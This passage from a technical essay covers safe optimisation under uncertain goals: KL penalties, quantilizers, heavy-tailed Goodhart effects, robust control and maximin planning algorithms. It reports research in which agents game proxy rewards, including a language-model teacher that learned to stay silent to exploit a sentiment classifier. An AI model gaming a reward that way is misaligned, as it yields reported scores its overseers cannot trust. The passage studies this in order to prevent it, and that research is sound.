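The adversary lowers the rewards for A and B, which the agent picks more often than the assistant did, and raises the reward for C. The three altered rewards are equal, so the agent has no reason to change its policy. It can expect at least 4.15 points under every reward function in the set.

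A larger λ lets the adversary do more, so λ has the opposite effect to β. Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with a pill worth 5 points and water that deducted 1 point per step. Agents with a heavier penalty withstood larger changes to the reward, but their guaranteed score was lower.

The guarantee covers only the rewards in that set, which needn't include the goals that worry the designer. The adversary can't lower one action's reward without raising another's, and can't lower any action's reward by more than λ log(1/π₀(a)). That limit is 4.6 points for A and about 1 point for C. G2 isn't in the set for any value of λ, because compared with the expected scores it lowers A and B without raising any other action. If G2 is the right goal, the policy in the table scores −1.7 on average. A designer who penalizes leaving the reference policy therefore still needs to list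 the candidate goals.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights from the base distribution.

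Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a) that the agent's utility function leaves out, and this cost is never negative. The designer trusts the base distribution γ enough to believe that its average hidden cost is at most c. Sampling from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \leq \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) \leq \frac{c}{q}.$$

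If an agent samples from the top 10% of actions in a base distribution, its expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of sampling from the whole distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

No other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a policy multiplied some action's probability by more than 1/q, an adversary could put all the hidden cost on that action and break the bound. Under this cap, the agent does best by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none. A maximiser that always picks an action with a base probability of one in a million could incur a hidden cost of a million times c.

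This limit resembles CVaR's, but it applies to the agent's choice of actions rather than the adversary's choice of goals. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the corresponding result for costs, where higher values are worse. If a non-negative cost has mean μ, its average over the worst fraction ε of cases can be as high as μ/ε. This happens when the cost is μ/ε with probability ε and zero otherwise.

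The designer still has to choose q. Suppose the utilities of actions from the base distribution are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average hidden cost is 0.02.

| Fraction q | Average utility | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
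| 0.1% | 3.37 | 20.00 | −16.63 |

The guarantee is highest near 5%. Utility grows slowly as the agent becomes more selective, while the possible cost grows in proportion to 1/q.

The post *when to use quantilization* considers what happens without the assumption that hidden effects are never positive. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but can't do more than a fixed amount of harm, either imitating the base distribution or maximising gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Large hidden gains and losses might cancel out in the base distribution, and a quantilizer could keep the losses while discarding the gains.

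### When the base distribution is unsafe

A quantilizer inherits the faults of its base distribution. Suppose one action in a million would cause a disaster that loses a million points. The average hidden loss is then 1 point, but sampling from the top 1% raises it to 100 if the disastrous action is in that 1%. Repetition compounds the risk, because an agent that samples twice from the top eighth of actions can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

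*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer built from a generative model is more dangerous than the model itself to the extent that it is more powerful. This is a fair objection to quantilizing as a way to make the model safer, but not to using a quantilizer instead of a maximiser when the model is safe and the task needs only a little selection.

The base is often a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitation doesn't keep an agent close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

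They also prove a stronger result about an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives some probability to every computable way of behaving, and more to simpler ones. When something unprecedented happens, this imitator still gives some probability to the person responding in a simple new way. An agent can use this to obtain nearly the highest possible reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small. The bound on that divergence depends on the complexity of the event and the utility function, among other things, but not directly on the amount of training data.

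Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the agent's base policy. A classifier rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply scored a neutral 0.5, and with a budget of 20 nats per conversation the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. It used most of the budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

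Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the person. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the agent asks for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. If one of the plausible models is correct, an agent within a given number of nats of this imitator is also within that number of nats of the person. The researchers couldn't test the proposal because they had no tractable way to compute the imitator.

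### Errors with heavy tails

A KL limit can fail even when the base policy is perfectly safe. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that if a proxy reward has such a tail under the base policy, an agent can make the average proxy reward arbitrarily high while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily small.

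The agent does this by making rewards above some very high threshold t slightly more common. If it raises their total probability to k/t, its average reward goes up by about k. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{k}{t}\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{reward} > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence required for a given average gain shrinks to zero as t rises. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is t⁻³. The agent can gain 10 points on average by raising the probability of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If the reward followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would require at least 50 nats.

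If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and the true utility has a light tail, the agent can earn an enormous proxy reward without improving on the base policy. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors and the true utility are independent and both have light tails, and the true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true utility without limit. But they think real errors probably aren't independent of true utility.

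Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models rated unusually highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and less than 0.03 points of reward. But they couldn't search every sequence, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

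The same result applies to an adversary who faces a KL penalty. If the agent's beliefs have a heavy tail of extremely low scores, the adversary can make the expected score as low as it likes with almost no penalty. The effective score is then minus infinity for every β, so raising the penalty doesn't help. The designer has to bound the scores or limit the adversary in another way. Bounding the scores is also risky. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore the difference between large and enormous losses if someone clipped its rewards.

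A stricter measure of departure is another option. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, the ratio a quantilizer caps at 1/q. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the expected proxy reward finite for a family of tails that includes some heavy ones. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher orders kept the proxy closer to a more trusted "gold" reward than a KL penalty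 did.

Capping probabilities limits the damage a bad proxy can do, but it doesn't make the proxy useful. When the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from error, a quantilizer with a very small q may do little better than its base distribution, and a larger q may work better.

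## Take the lessons of robust control

Control engineers have designed systems to withstand imagined adversaries for over forty years. These adversaries usually attack the agent's model of how the world works, not its goal, so only some of what the engineers learned applies to uncertainty about goals.

### Optimal on average, but fragile

A controller is a policy that reads a machine's sensors and sets its motor, valve or rudder. By the 1970s engineers had a standard way to design one, called LQG because it assumes linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. An LQG controller minimises expected cost under a single model, with no allowance for errors in that model. If the controller can observe the machine's whole state without noise, the optimal design still tolerates large model errors. The machine stays stable even if it responds only half as strongly to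 commands as the model predicts. Real controllers have to estimate the state from noisy readings, and engineers wanted to know how much model error these controllers were guaranteed to tolerate.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in an abstract of three words: "There are none." The proof is an example with two state variables. If commands have m times the effect that the model assumes, the machine can be stable only if

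$$1 + (1-m)\,f d > 0, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+s},$$

where q is the weight on keeping the state near its target and s is the strength of the noise that disturbs it. With q and s both equal to 1, the machine becomes unstable once commands have 5.6% more effect than the model assumes. With both equal to 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough.

A Bayesian can reply that the designer should have put a probability distribution on m. That seems right, because a designer who gave some probability to m = 1.06 would have seen that this controller's expected cost was enormous. The example is therefore evidence against averaging over a model that leaves out its own likely errors, not against averaging itself. Doyle recommended that engineers test the margins of every design, and suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the state estimator. Other control theorists went further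 and began to design for the worst case over a set of models close to the original.

### A game against a disturbance

In H-infinity control, the best-known of these methods, the adversary chooses a disturbance w. The designer adds up the squares of everything unwanted, such as distance from the target and control effort, and looks for a controller that keeps this total below γ² times the sum of the squared disturbances, whatever the disturbances are. The H-infinity norm measures the largest factor by which a system amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. This is a zero-sum game in which the adversary is penalized γ² per unit of squared disturbance. A large γ², like a large β, means a weak adversary.

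The game is easy to solve for a single step. Suppose the state is x units from its target, the agent applies a correction u, and the adversary sees u and then adds w:

$$\min_u \max_w \left[(x+u+w)^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2\right].$$

If γ² is above 1, the adversary's best choice is w = (x + u)/(γ² − 1). Substituting this leaves the agent to minimise

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1}(x+u)^2 + u^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = -\frac{\gamma^2}{2\gamma^2-1}\,x.$$

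With no adversary (γ² infinite), the agent corrects half of the error. At γ² = 2 it corrects two thirds, and as γ² approaches 1 the correction approaches the whole error. The table gives the cost when x = 3, excluding the adversary's penalty.

| Price γ² | Correction u | Cost if w = −1 | Cost if w = 0 | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
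| 2 | −2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 1 | −3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

So pessimism can make an agent act more strongly. On the shared drive, the pessimistic agent deleted less, because the danger came from deleting. Here the danger comes from outside, and an agent that leaves the state far from its target is more exposed to it.

The table also shows that an adversary can be too strong. The correction of −3 has twice the cost of −1.5 when there is no disturbance, and does no better than −2 against a disturbance of 2. If γ² is below 1, a large enough disturbance adds more to the cost than its penalty subtracts, so the adversary can raise the cost without limit. No controller can prevent this, because the disturbance arrives after the correction and passes straight into the state. At exactly 1, only a full correction keeps the cost finite.

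Peter Whittle's work on risk-sensitive control led to the same policies with no adversary in sight. Suppose w is now random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent minimises

$$\beta \log E\left[e^{\text{cost}/\beta}\right],$$

which is the effective score from the KL penalty, rewritten for costs. If β = 2γ², the agent chooses exactly the same u as in the game. Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, extends Whittle's approach to agents who discount the future, and again describes their behaviour as a pessimistic choice.

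If β is 2 or less, every action has an infinite effective loss, which Whittle called breakdown. The probability of a large disturbance w falls like $e^{-w^2/2}$, but the exponential of its loss grows like $e^{w^2/\beta}$, so at low β the rare disasters outweigh everything else. The agent then has no basis for preferring one action to another. Bounding the losses prevents this, as it does when an agent's beliefs are heavy-tailed.

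### Say where the model may be wrong

The adversary in the one-step game may add any disturbance within its limits, so the designer doesn't have to specify what might be wrong with the model. Engineers call this unstructured uncertainty. With structured uncertainty, the designer specifies which parts of the model are uncertain, and the adversary may change only those.

Suppose x = 3 again, and the only doubt is about how well the correction works. It may have anything from half to one and a half times its intended effect. The worst case is half, and the best choice is u = −1.2, which has a worst-case cost of 7.2. An agent that ignored the doubt would choose −1.5 and have a worst-case cost of 7.31. An agent that prepared for an arbitrary disturbance at γ² = 2 would do even worse, choosing −2 with a worst-case cost of 8. If instead the correction is reliable but x could be anywhere from 1.5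 to 4.5, the best choice is −2.25. The agent should therefore correct less when it is unsure of its own influence and more when it is unsure of the size of the problem.

The same thing can go wrong in realistic models. *Modeling Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Williams, 2003) took a two-equation model of American inflation and output and computed an interest-rate rule to withstand the widest possible range of unstructured disturbances. The rule raised interest rates by 3.10 points for each point of inflation and by 1.41 for each point by which output exceeded its sustainable level. The paper then re-estimated the model with a few extra time lags. Under this rule, the economy became unstable for some parameter values inside a 20% confidence region, which are statistically very close to the estimates. A version of the milder Taylor rule, with responses of 1.5 and 0.5, kept it stable throughout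 at least a 60% region. The stronger rule did badly because it relied on an accurate estimate of how strongly interest rates affect output, and the unstructured adversary could not make that estimate wrong.

A designer who names the doubtful parts can still allow too many combinations of errors. In another analysis, Onatski and Williams limited each kind of error separately and discarded the information about which errors go together. This left a set of models so large that no interest-rate rule could guarantee stability.

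### How strong an adversary the data allow

*Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) proposes a way to choose the penalty β. Solving the game at a given penalty produces a worst-case model. A hypothetical statistician then receives a data set the same length as the real one, equally likely to have come from the agent's own model or the worst-case model, and picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the probability that the statistician picks the wrong model. It is 50% if the models are identical and approaches zero as they diverge. If the statistician would nearly always be right, the existing data would already have shown the worst-case model to be wrong, and the designer should raise the penalty.

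Hansen and Sargent applied this to economist Laurence Ball's small model of monetary policy. With 147 observations and β = 25, the statistician would still be wrong a quarter of the time. Hansen and Sargent conclude that a central bank could reasonably guard against an adversary of that strength.

In the one-step game with x = 3 and noise of standard deviation 1, the adversary shifts the average disturbance from 0 to w = 3/(2γ² − 1). If the agent has n earlier observations made in the same state, the detection error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −w√n/2. The table shows the penalties on the disturbance that make this probability 25%.

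| Earlier observations | Price γ² | Adversary's shift w | Correction u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.35 | −2.17 |
| 10 | 4.02 | 0.43 | −1.71 |
| 100 | 11.6 | 0.13 | −1.57 |

With 100 observations the agent acts almost as it would with no adversary. Choosing 25% is still a judgement, and being hard to detect doesn't make a model likely. But a designer can defend an error probability more easily than a value of β, which depends on the units of the scores and on the problem.

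*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes the result as surrounding the agent's model with a cloud of other models that are hard to distinguish from it with finite data. It also shows that, under certain conditions, the worst-case model works like a least favourable prior, so the designer can ask whether it is reasonable to believe.

### What happened in monetary policy

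Economists have argued about these methods mostly in connection with central banks. The older advice comes from William Brainard, who in 1967 considered a policymaker trying to cancel a shock x with a policy r. The policy has an average effect of k per unit, with variance v. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, gives the policy that minimises the expected squared error:

$$r = \frac{x}{k + v/k}.$$

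If k = 1 and the standard deviation of the effect is 0.5, the policymaker should cancel only 80% of the shock, because a stronger policy would add more noise. Central bankers came to treat this result as a general argument for caution. When Thomas Sargent and others applied robust control to monetary policy around 2000, they found that an uncertain policymaker should often respond more strongly, which seemed to contradict Brainard.

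Barlevy argues that the two sides were guarding against different things. In Brainard's problem, the worst-case rule is also cautious, sometimes absurdly so. If the policymaker knows only that the effect lies within a range of positive numbers, the best worst-case policy is x divided by the midpoint of the range. If the range includes negative numbers, the best policy is to do nothing. A range from 0.01 to 1.99 therefore leads to full cancellation, while a range from −0.01 to 2.01 leads to no action. For either range, the worst-case losses of these two policies differ by only about 2%, but if the effect is actually 1, full cancellation removes the whole error and doing nothing removes none of it. Barlevy thinks such a small difference in worst-case losses shouldn't decide the policy.

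Doubt about how long shocks last has the opposite effect. Suppose a fraction ρ of each shock carries over to the next period, and the policymaker cancels a fixed fraction a of the last shock before seeing the next one. If the policymaker knows that ρ is 0.7, a should be 0.7. If ρ could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, underreacting to a persistent shock does more damage than overreacting to a brief one, because the errors last longer. The worst-case rule therefore sets a at about 0.77. An expected-value policymaker who thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely sets it higher still, at about 0.82. So what the policymaker was unsure about mattered more than whether it averaged over the possibilities or assumed the worst.

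Onatski and Williams found something similar when they asked why robust rules had been so forceful. The main reason was the possibility of very slow drifts in inflation, which their short-run model was not meant to describe. When they considered only uncertainty about swings lasting 6 to 32 quarters, the robust rules became milder.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, compared the methods in *Avoiding Nash Inflation* by simulating a central bank that re-estimates the trade-off between inflation and unemployment every period. The bank doesn't account for its own policy's effect on the data, so it repeatedly lets inflation rise and then brings it down. The table gives the average loss under each method, relative to the loss when the bank treats its latest estimates as true.

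| How the central bank treats its doubts | Relative loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores them | 1.00 |
| Bayesian allowance for estimation error | 1.07 |
| Unstructured adversary, price 10% above breakdown | 1.64 |
| Unstructured adversary, price 1% above breakdown | 2.52 |
| Structured adversary, range of 0.2 standard errors | 1.10 |
| Structured adversary, range of 0.25 standard errors | 0.79 |
| Structured adversary, range of 2 standard errors | 0.90 |

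A central bank that could credibly commit to low inflation would have had a loss of 0.77, so planning against the best structured adversary nearly removed the problem. The Bayesian method failed because it treated the drift in the estimates as random error, when the bank itself was causing it. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen concluded that unstructured robust control was "too potent for the disease" and that a policymaker needs some idea of where the model is wrong.

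That is fair for the two adversaries near breakdown. With a price six times the breakdown level, the unstructured adversary raised the loss by only 3%, though it still didn't help. The structured results are also less reassuring than the best figure suggests, since a slightly narrower range turned a gain of 21% into a loss of 10%. All of this comes from one very simple model. (Christopher Sims and other critics reject the worst-case criterion itself, because it can violate the sure-thing principle.)

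### From uncertain dynamics to uncertain goals

A designer with several candidate goals should first specify which parts of the goal are in doubt. On the shared drive, only the value of the old project files is in doubt. An adversary allowed to change only that value cannot affect C's score, which gives the agent a reason to choose C. If the adversary may subtract points from any action, it can lower C's score too, and the agent loses that reason. Similarly, the robot in Lavaland had good reason to doubt the weight on lava, but no good reason to doubt that it should reach the target.

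Doing little is not always safe, as with the car on the motorway. If the shared drive is about to fill up and stop everyone's work, C may be the risky choice. The designer can also start with a high penalty on the adversary and lower it gradually, watching for the point where the agent's choices change abruptly or all of its options look equally bad.

Other parts of robust control depend on having a fixed goal. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, show that when dynamics are linear and costs quadratic, a robust agent can first work out the best action for any given future and then forecast the future. Doubt about the model makes the forecasts more pessimistic but doesn't change the first step. An agent that doubts its goal can't separate the steps, because the best action for a given future depends on which goal is right. Unlike a controller with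 a single cost function, it also faces an adversary that changes the scale used to measure damage, so its candidate goals need a common zero and unit.

Their example of a household deciding how much to save raises a further problem for agents that infer goals from behaviour. The household weights each period's wellbeing at 0.9971 times that of the period before, and it fears that its model of its future income is wrong. It saves exactly as much as a household with no such fear and a weight of 0.9995, so someone who watched only its saving could mistake its fear for patience. An observer would need other evidence to tell the two households apart, such as the different values they would put on risky assets.

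Feedback is also less reliable for correcting a wrong goal than for correcting a physical disturbance. When a gust pushes an aircraft off course, the next sensor reading shows the error and the controller can correct it. When an agent pursues the wrong goal, its measured score may rise as it expected, showing no error to correct.

For the same reason, the detection test works only if the candidate goals predict different data. If the owner of the shared drive never mentions the old files, G1 and G2 fit the record equally well, and the detection error probability stays at 50% however long the record is. Under the test, the adversary could then choose G2 outright, even if the designer had other good reasons for giving G1 a probability of 0.8. Suppose instead that the owner sometimes mentions the files, and 70% of those messages are dismissive under G1 but 30% under G2. After one such message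 the error probability is 30%, and after three it is about 22%. A designer with a threshold of 25% would let the adversary replace G1 with G2 after one message but not after three.

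## Solve the game against the adversary

With three actions and two goals, a designer can find the maximin policy by looking at a table. An agent with 20 states and four actions in each has about a trillion deterministic policies, and its uncertainty set may contain infinitely many goals. The usual methods for such problems repeatedly call an ordinary planner, a program that finds the best policy for one known reward function.

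### Policies as points and goals as weights

The robot in Lavaland scored a path by multiplying each of its features by a weight. The same works for a whole policy. If φ(s) lists the features of state s, the policy's expected feature counts are

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t)\right],$$

and its score under a goal with weights w is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same score under every goal, so the agent can search over feature counts instead of policies. The achievable feature counts form a convex set P with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy.

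Maximin then becomes a linear program, which asks for the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities:

$$\max_{\mu \in P,\; z} z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \leq w \cdot \mu \ \text{ for every } w \in W.$$

Here W is the uncertainty set and z is the score the agent can guarantee. If the agent on the shared drive plays A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the inequalities are z ≤ 10a + 6b + c for G1 and z ≤ −4a + c for G2. No mixture scores more than 1 under G2, so the solution is c = 1 and z = 1.

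In a problem with many steps, the unknowns are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. They can't be negative, and in every state the departures must balance the arrivals. For the agent with 20 states, the designer therefore solves for 80 unknowns instead of comparing a trillion policies. If W is a finite list, each goal adds one inequality. If W contains all the weights that satisfy certain linear inequalities, the adversary's search for the worst goal is also a linear program. The designer can replace it with its dual, a maximisation with the same value, and merge the two searches into one program.

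### Every goal that fits an expert

Often nobody can write down the inequalities that define W. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, start from an expert with feature counts $\mu_E$. Their adversary may choose any goal under which the expert comes within ε of the best achievable score:

$$w \cdot \mu_E \geq w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mu \in P.$$

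There is an inequality for every policy, but the planner can find the one that a proposed goal is most likely to break by computing the best policy for that goal. If this policy beats the expert by more than ε, its inequality excludes the goal from the set. This test is called a separation oracle. By a classical theorem, the planner can also be used to test whether proposed feature counts are achievable. With both tests, the ellipsoid method can solve the linear program exactly in polynomial time. It encloses the solution in an ellipsoid and uses each broken inequality to shrink the ellipsoid.

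Because the ellipsoid method is slow in practice, Huang and colleagues also have the two players play the game in rounds. In each round, the agent adds up all the weights that the adversary has chosen so far and takes the best policy for the total. The adversary adds up the feature counts of the agent's past policies and picks the permitted goal that is worst for that total. Both players add random noise to their totals, which keeps small changes from swinging their choices back and forth. After T rounds, the agent picks one of its T policies at random and follows it. Neither player could have done much better with any single fixed choice, so the averages of their choices nearly solve the game. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the agent's worst expected score falls short of the maximin value by at most

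$$\frac{k^2\left(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\right)}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where k is the number of features.

This guarantee is loose. With five features and 5,000 rounds, it allows a shortfall of 4.8 points at 95% confidence, although no weight is larger than 1. Reducing that shortfall to 0.1 would take about 12 million rounds. Far fewer seem to be enough in practice. On a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, the method appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

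In the main experiment, the expert crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the maximin agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid with a fifth kind. Over 100 runs, the maximin agent never touched the fifth terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. An agent that guessed a random penalty for the fifth terrain sometimes crossed it. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the maximin agent kept further away from the fifth terrain but occasionally landed on it. The researchers compared only which terrain the agents crossed, so these results don't show how much the maximin agent lost by being cautious.

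In another experiment, an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, with a zone of unknown value on either side. After seeing only an expert who avoided the left-hand zone, the agent avoided both zones. When it had also seen an expert who entered the right-hand zone, it went there, because the adversary could no longer choose a goal that made the zone harmful.

The set W discards some of the evidence in the expert's behavior, because Huang and colleagues' adversary can choose any goal that passes the test as freely as any other. Suppose an expert takes a route worth 100 under one goal and 70 under another, although a different route is worth 90 under both. With ε at 25, both goals pass the test, and the maximin agent takes the other route to be sure of 90. (Any ε above zero leads to the same choice, because the adversary can then find a blend of the two goals under which the expert's route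 scores less than 90.) But an expert with the 70-point goal would have given up 20 points by taking the first route, so the expert's choice is evidence for the 100-point goal, and a Bayesian would use it.

A goal that weights every feature at zero also passes the test, whatever the expert does. If the adversary may choose this goal, maximin again gives the agent little guidance, so the designer should fix at least one weight in advance, such as the value of reaching the target.

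### Beating the expert

The designer can weaken the adversary by saying which features are good. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), assume that more of a feature never lowers the score. Their adversary chooses weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, and the agent maximises its worst lead over the expert:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{w} \left[w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E\right].$$

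The agent can always secure a lead of at least zero by copying the expert. If some policy has more of every feature than the expert, the agent can beat the expert under every permitted goal. An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng matched the expert's feature counts, so it copied bad experts as closely as good ones.

Syed and Schapire solve the game with multiplicative weights. The adversary starts with equal weights on all k features. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the current weights, and the adversary then shrinks each feature's weight, shrinking it more the better the policy did on that feature. This shifts relative weight to the features that the policy neglects. The number of rounds grows in proportion to ln k, so going from 10 features to 100 only doubles it, whereas the bound for the earlier method grows twentyfold. Huang and colleagues couldn't use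 this algorithm because their adversary would need a separate weight for every corner of W, and W can have exponentially many corners.

Syed and Schapire tested their method on a simulated three-lane highway, with features that favoured speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Expert | Expert's driving | Agent's driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast and indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
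| Slow and trying to crash | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |
| None | | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |

The agent drove better than both experts, but it drove worse after watching the fast one than it would have with no expert. Subtracting the expert's score compares the agent's driving with the expert's, so if the agent had slowed down to avoid every collision, it would have fallen behind the fast expert under a goal that values only speed.

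A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the guaranteed lead drops to zero and the agent goes back to mimicking the expert.

### Building the game up from a few options

In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), McMahan, Gordon and Blum wanted a robot to cross a room while avoiding an opponent's hidden sensors. Their double oracle method starts each player with a short list of options. A linear program solves the small game between the two lists, which gives each player a mixture of its listed options. Each player then searches all of its options for the best reply to the other's mixture and adds that reply to its list. The process repeats until neither player finds a better reply than those already on its list.

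The method can find the minimax-regret policy for the shared drive. A has a regret of 0 under G1 and 5 under G2, B has 4 and 1, and C has 9 and 0. Suppose the agent starts with A and the adversary with G1.

| Round | Agent's list | Adversary's list | The full game's value lies between | Added next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | G1 | 0 and 5 | G2 |
| 2 | A | G1, G2 | 0 and 5 | C |
| 3 | A, C | G1, G2 | 2.07 and 3.21 | B |
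| 4 | A, B, C | G1, G2 | 2.5 and 2.5 | Nothing |

In round 3 the agent plays A with probability 9/14 and C with probability 5/14, which gives an expected regret of 45/14, or about 3.21, under either goal. The adversary gives G1 a probability of 5/14. Against that mixture, B has an expected regret of 4 × 5/14 + 1 × 9/14, or about 2.07, so the agent adds B and reaches the mixture given earlier, with A at 3/8, B at 5/8 and an expected regret of 2.5. The adversary now gives each goal a probability of 1/2, and C would have an expected regret of 4.5, so the agent drops it.

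The two bounds let a designer stop early and know how far the policy could be from the best. The upper bound is the worst-case regret of the agent's current mixture, and the lower bound is the regret of the agent's best reply to the adversary's current mixture.

On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues' method took 18 seconds and 30 rounds. Solving the linear program directly took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran low on memory. Even on their smallest problem, the method took 1.9 seconds, compared with 57 seconds for the direct solution. The lists stay short because most policies, such as paths that take the robot far out of its way, are never a best reply.

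The researchers apply the same method to conflicting goals. They imagine a welding robot competition with three judges, one who cares about speed, one about power use and one about precision. Any judge can eliminate a robot. If each judge's preference is a candidate goal, solving the game gives the policy with the highest minimum score across the judges.

The lists don't always stay short. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in some types of game. It also surveys versions in which the players use machine learning to find approximate replies, which makes much larger games manageable. But an adversary that can't find the exact best reply gives only a lower bound on how much the agent could lose, so the agent's policy may look safe only because the adversary searched badly.

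Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAP-DO*, speed up the method for designers who must solve many similar games. They train a model on solved games to suggest the opening lists, but still check each solution against every option. They also prove that if no payoff changes by more than δ, the gap between the upper and lower bounds for a given solution grows by at most 2δ. A designer who slightly revises the goals' scores may therefore be able to keep the old policy.

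All these calculations assume that the agent learns nothing about the adversary's choice while it acts. McMahan and colleagues point out that their robot can't plan to check whether a path is being watched before following it. Allowing such checks turns the task into a partially observable decision process, which is much harder to solve. For the same reason, the solution for the shared drive leaves out asking the owner.

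### Whether to let the agent randomise

The agent on the shared drive mixes A and B because each does well where the other does badly. But the regret of 2.5 is an average over the agent's random choices. If G2 is right, the agent has a regret of 5 three times in eight, which is higher than any regret it could have by always choosing B.

Security planners randomise patrols and inspections because attackers can exploit a fixed schedule, as Wang and colleagues explain. A forgetful owner isn't looking for a pattern to exploit, so a designer may prefer a single action, especially if the decision happens only once or if people in identical situations should get identical treatment. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give medical decisions as a case where regulators must scrutinise the policy before anyone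 uses it. Regulators would probably find it hard to approve a policy that chose a patient's treatment at random.

Ruling out randomisation raises the guaranteed regret from 2.5 to 4 and makes the calculation harder. The agent can no longer adjust probabilities smoothly, so the linear program becomes a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In Rigter and colleagues' tests, this approach did not solve simulated medical problems within an average of 600 seconds. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in their mixture must meet the mixture's guarantee by itself, but the agent would have to know the true goal to be sure which one.

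### Why minimax regret is harder to compute

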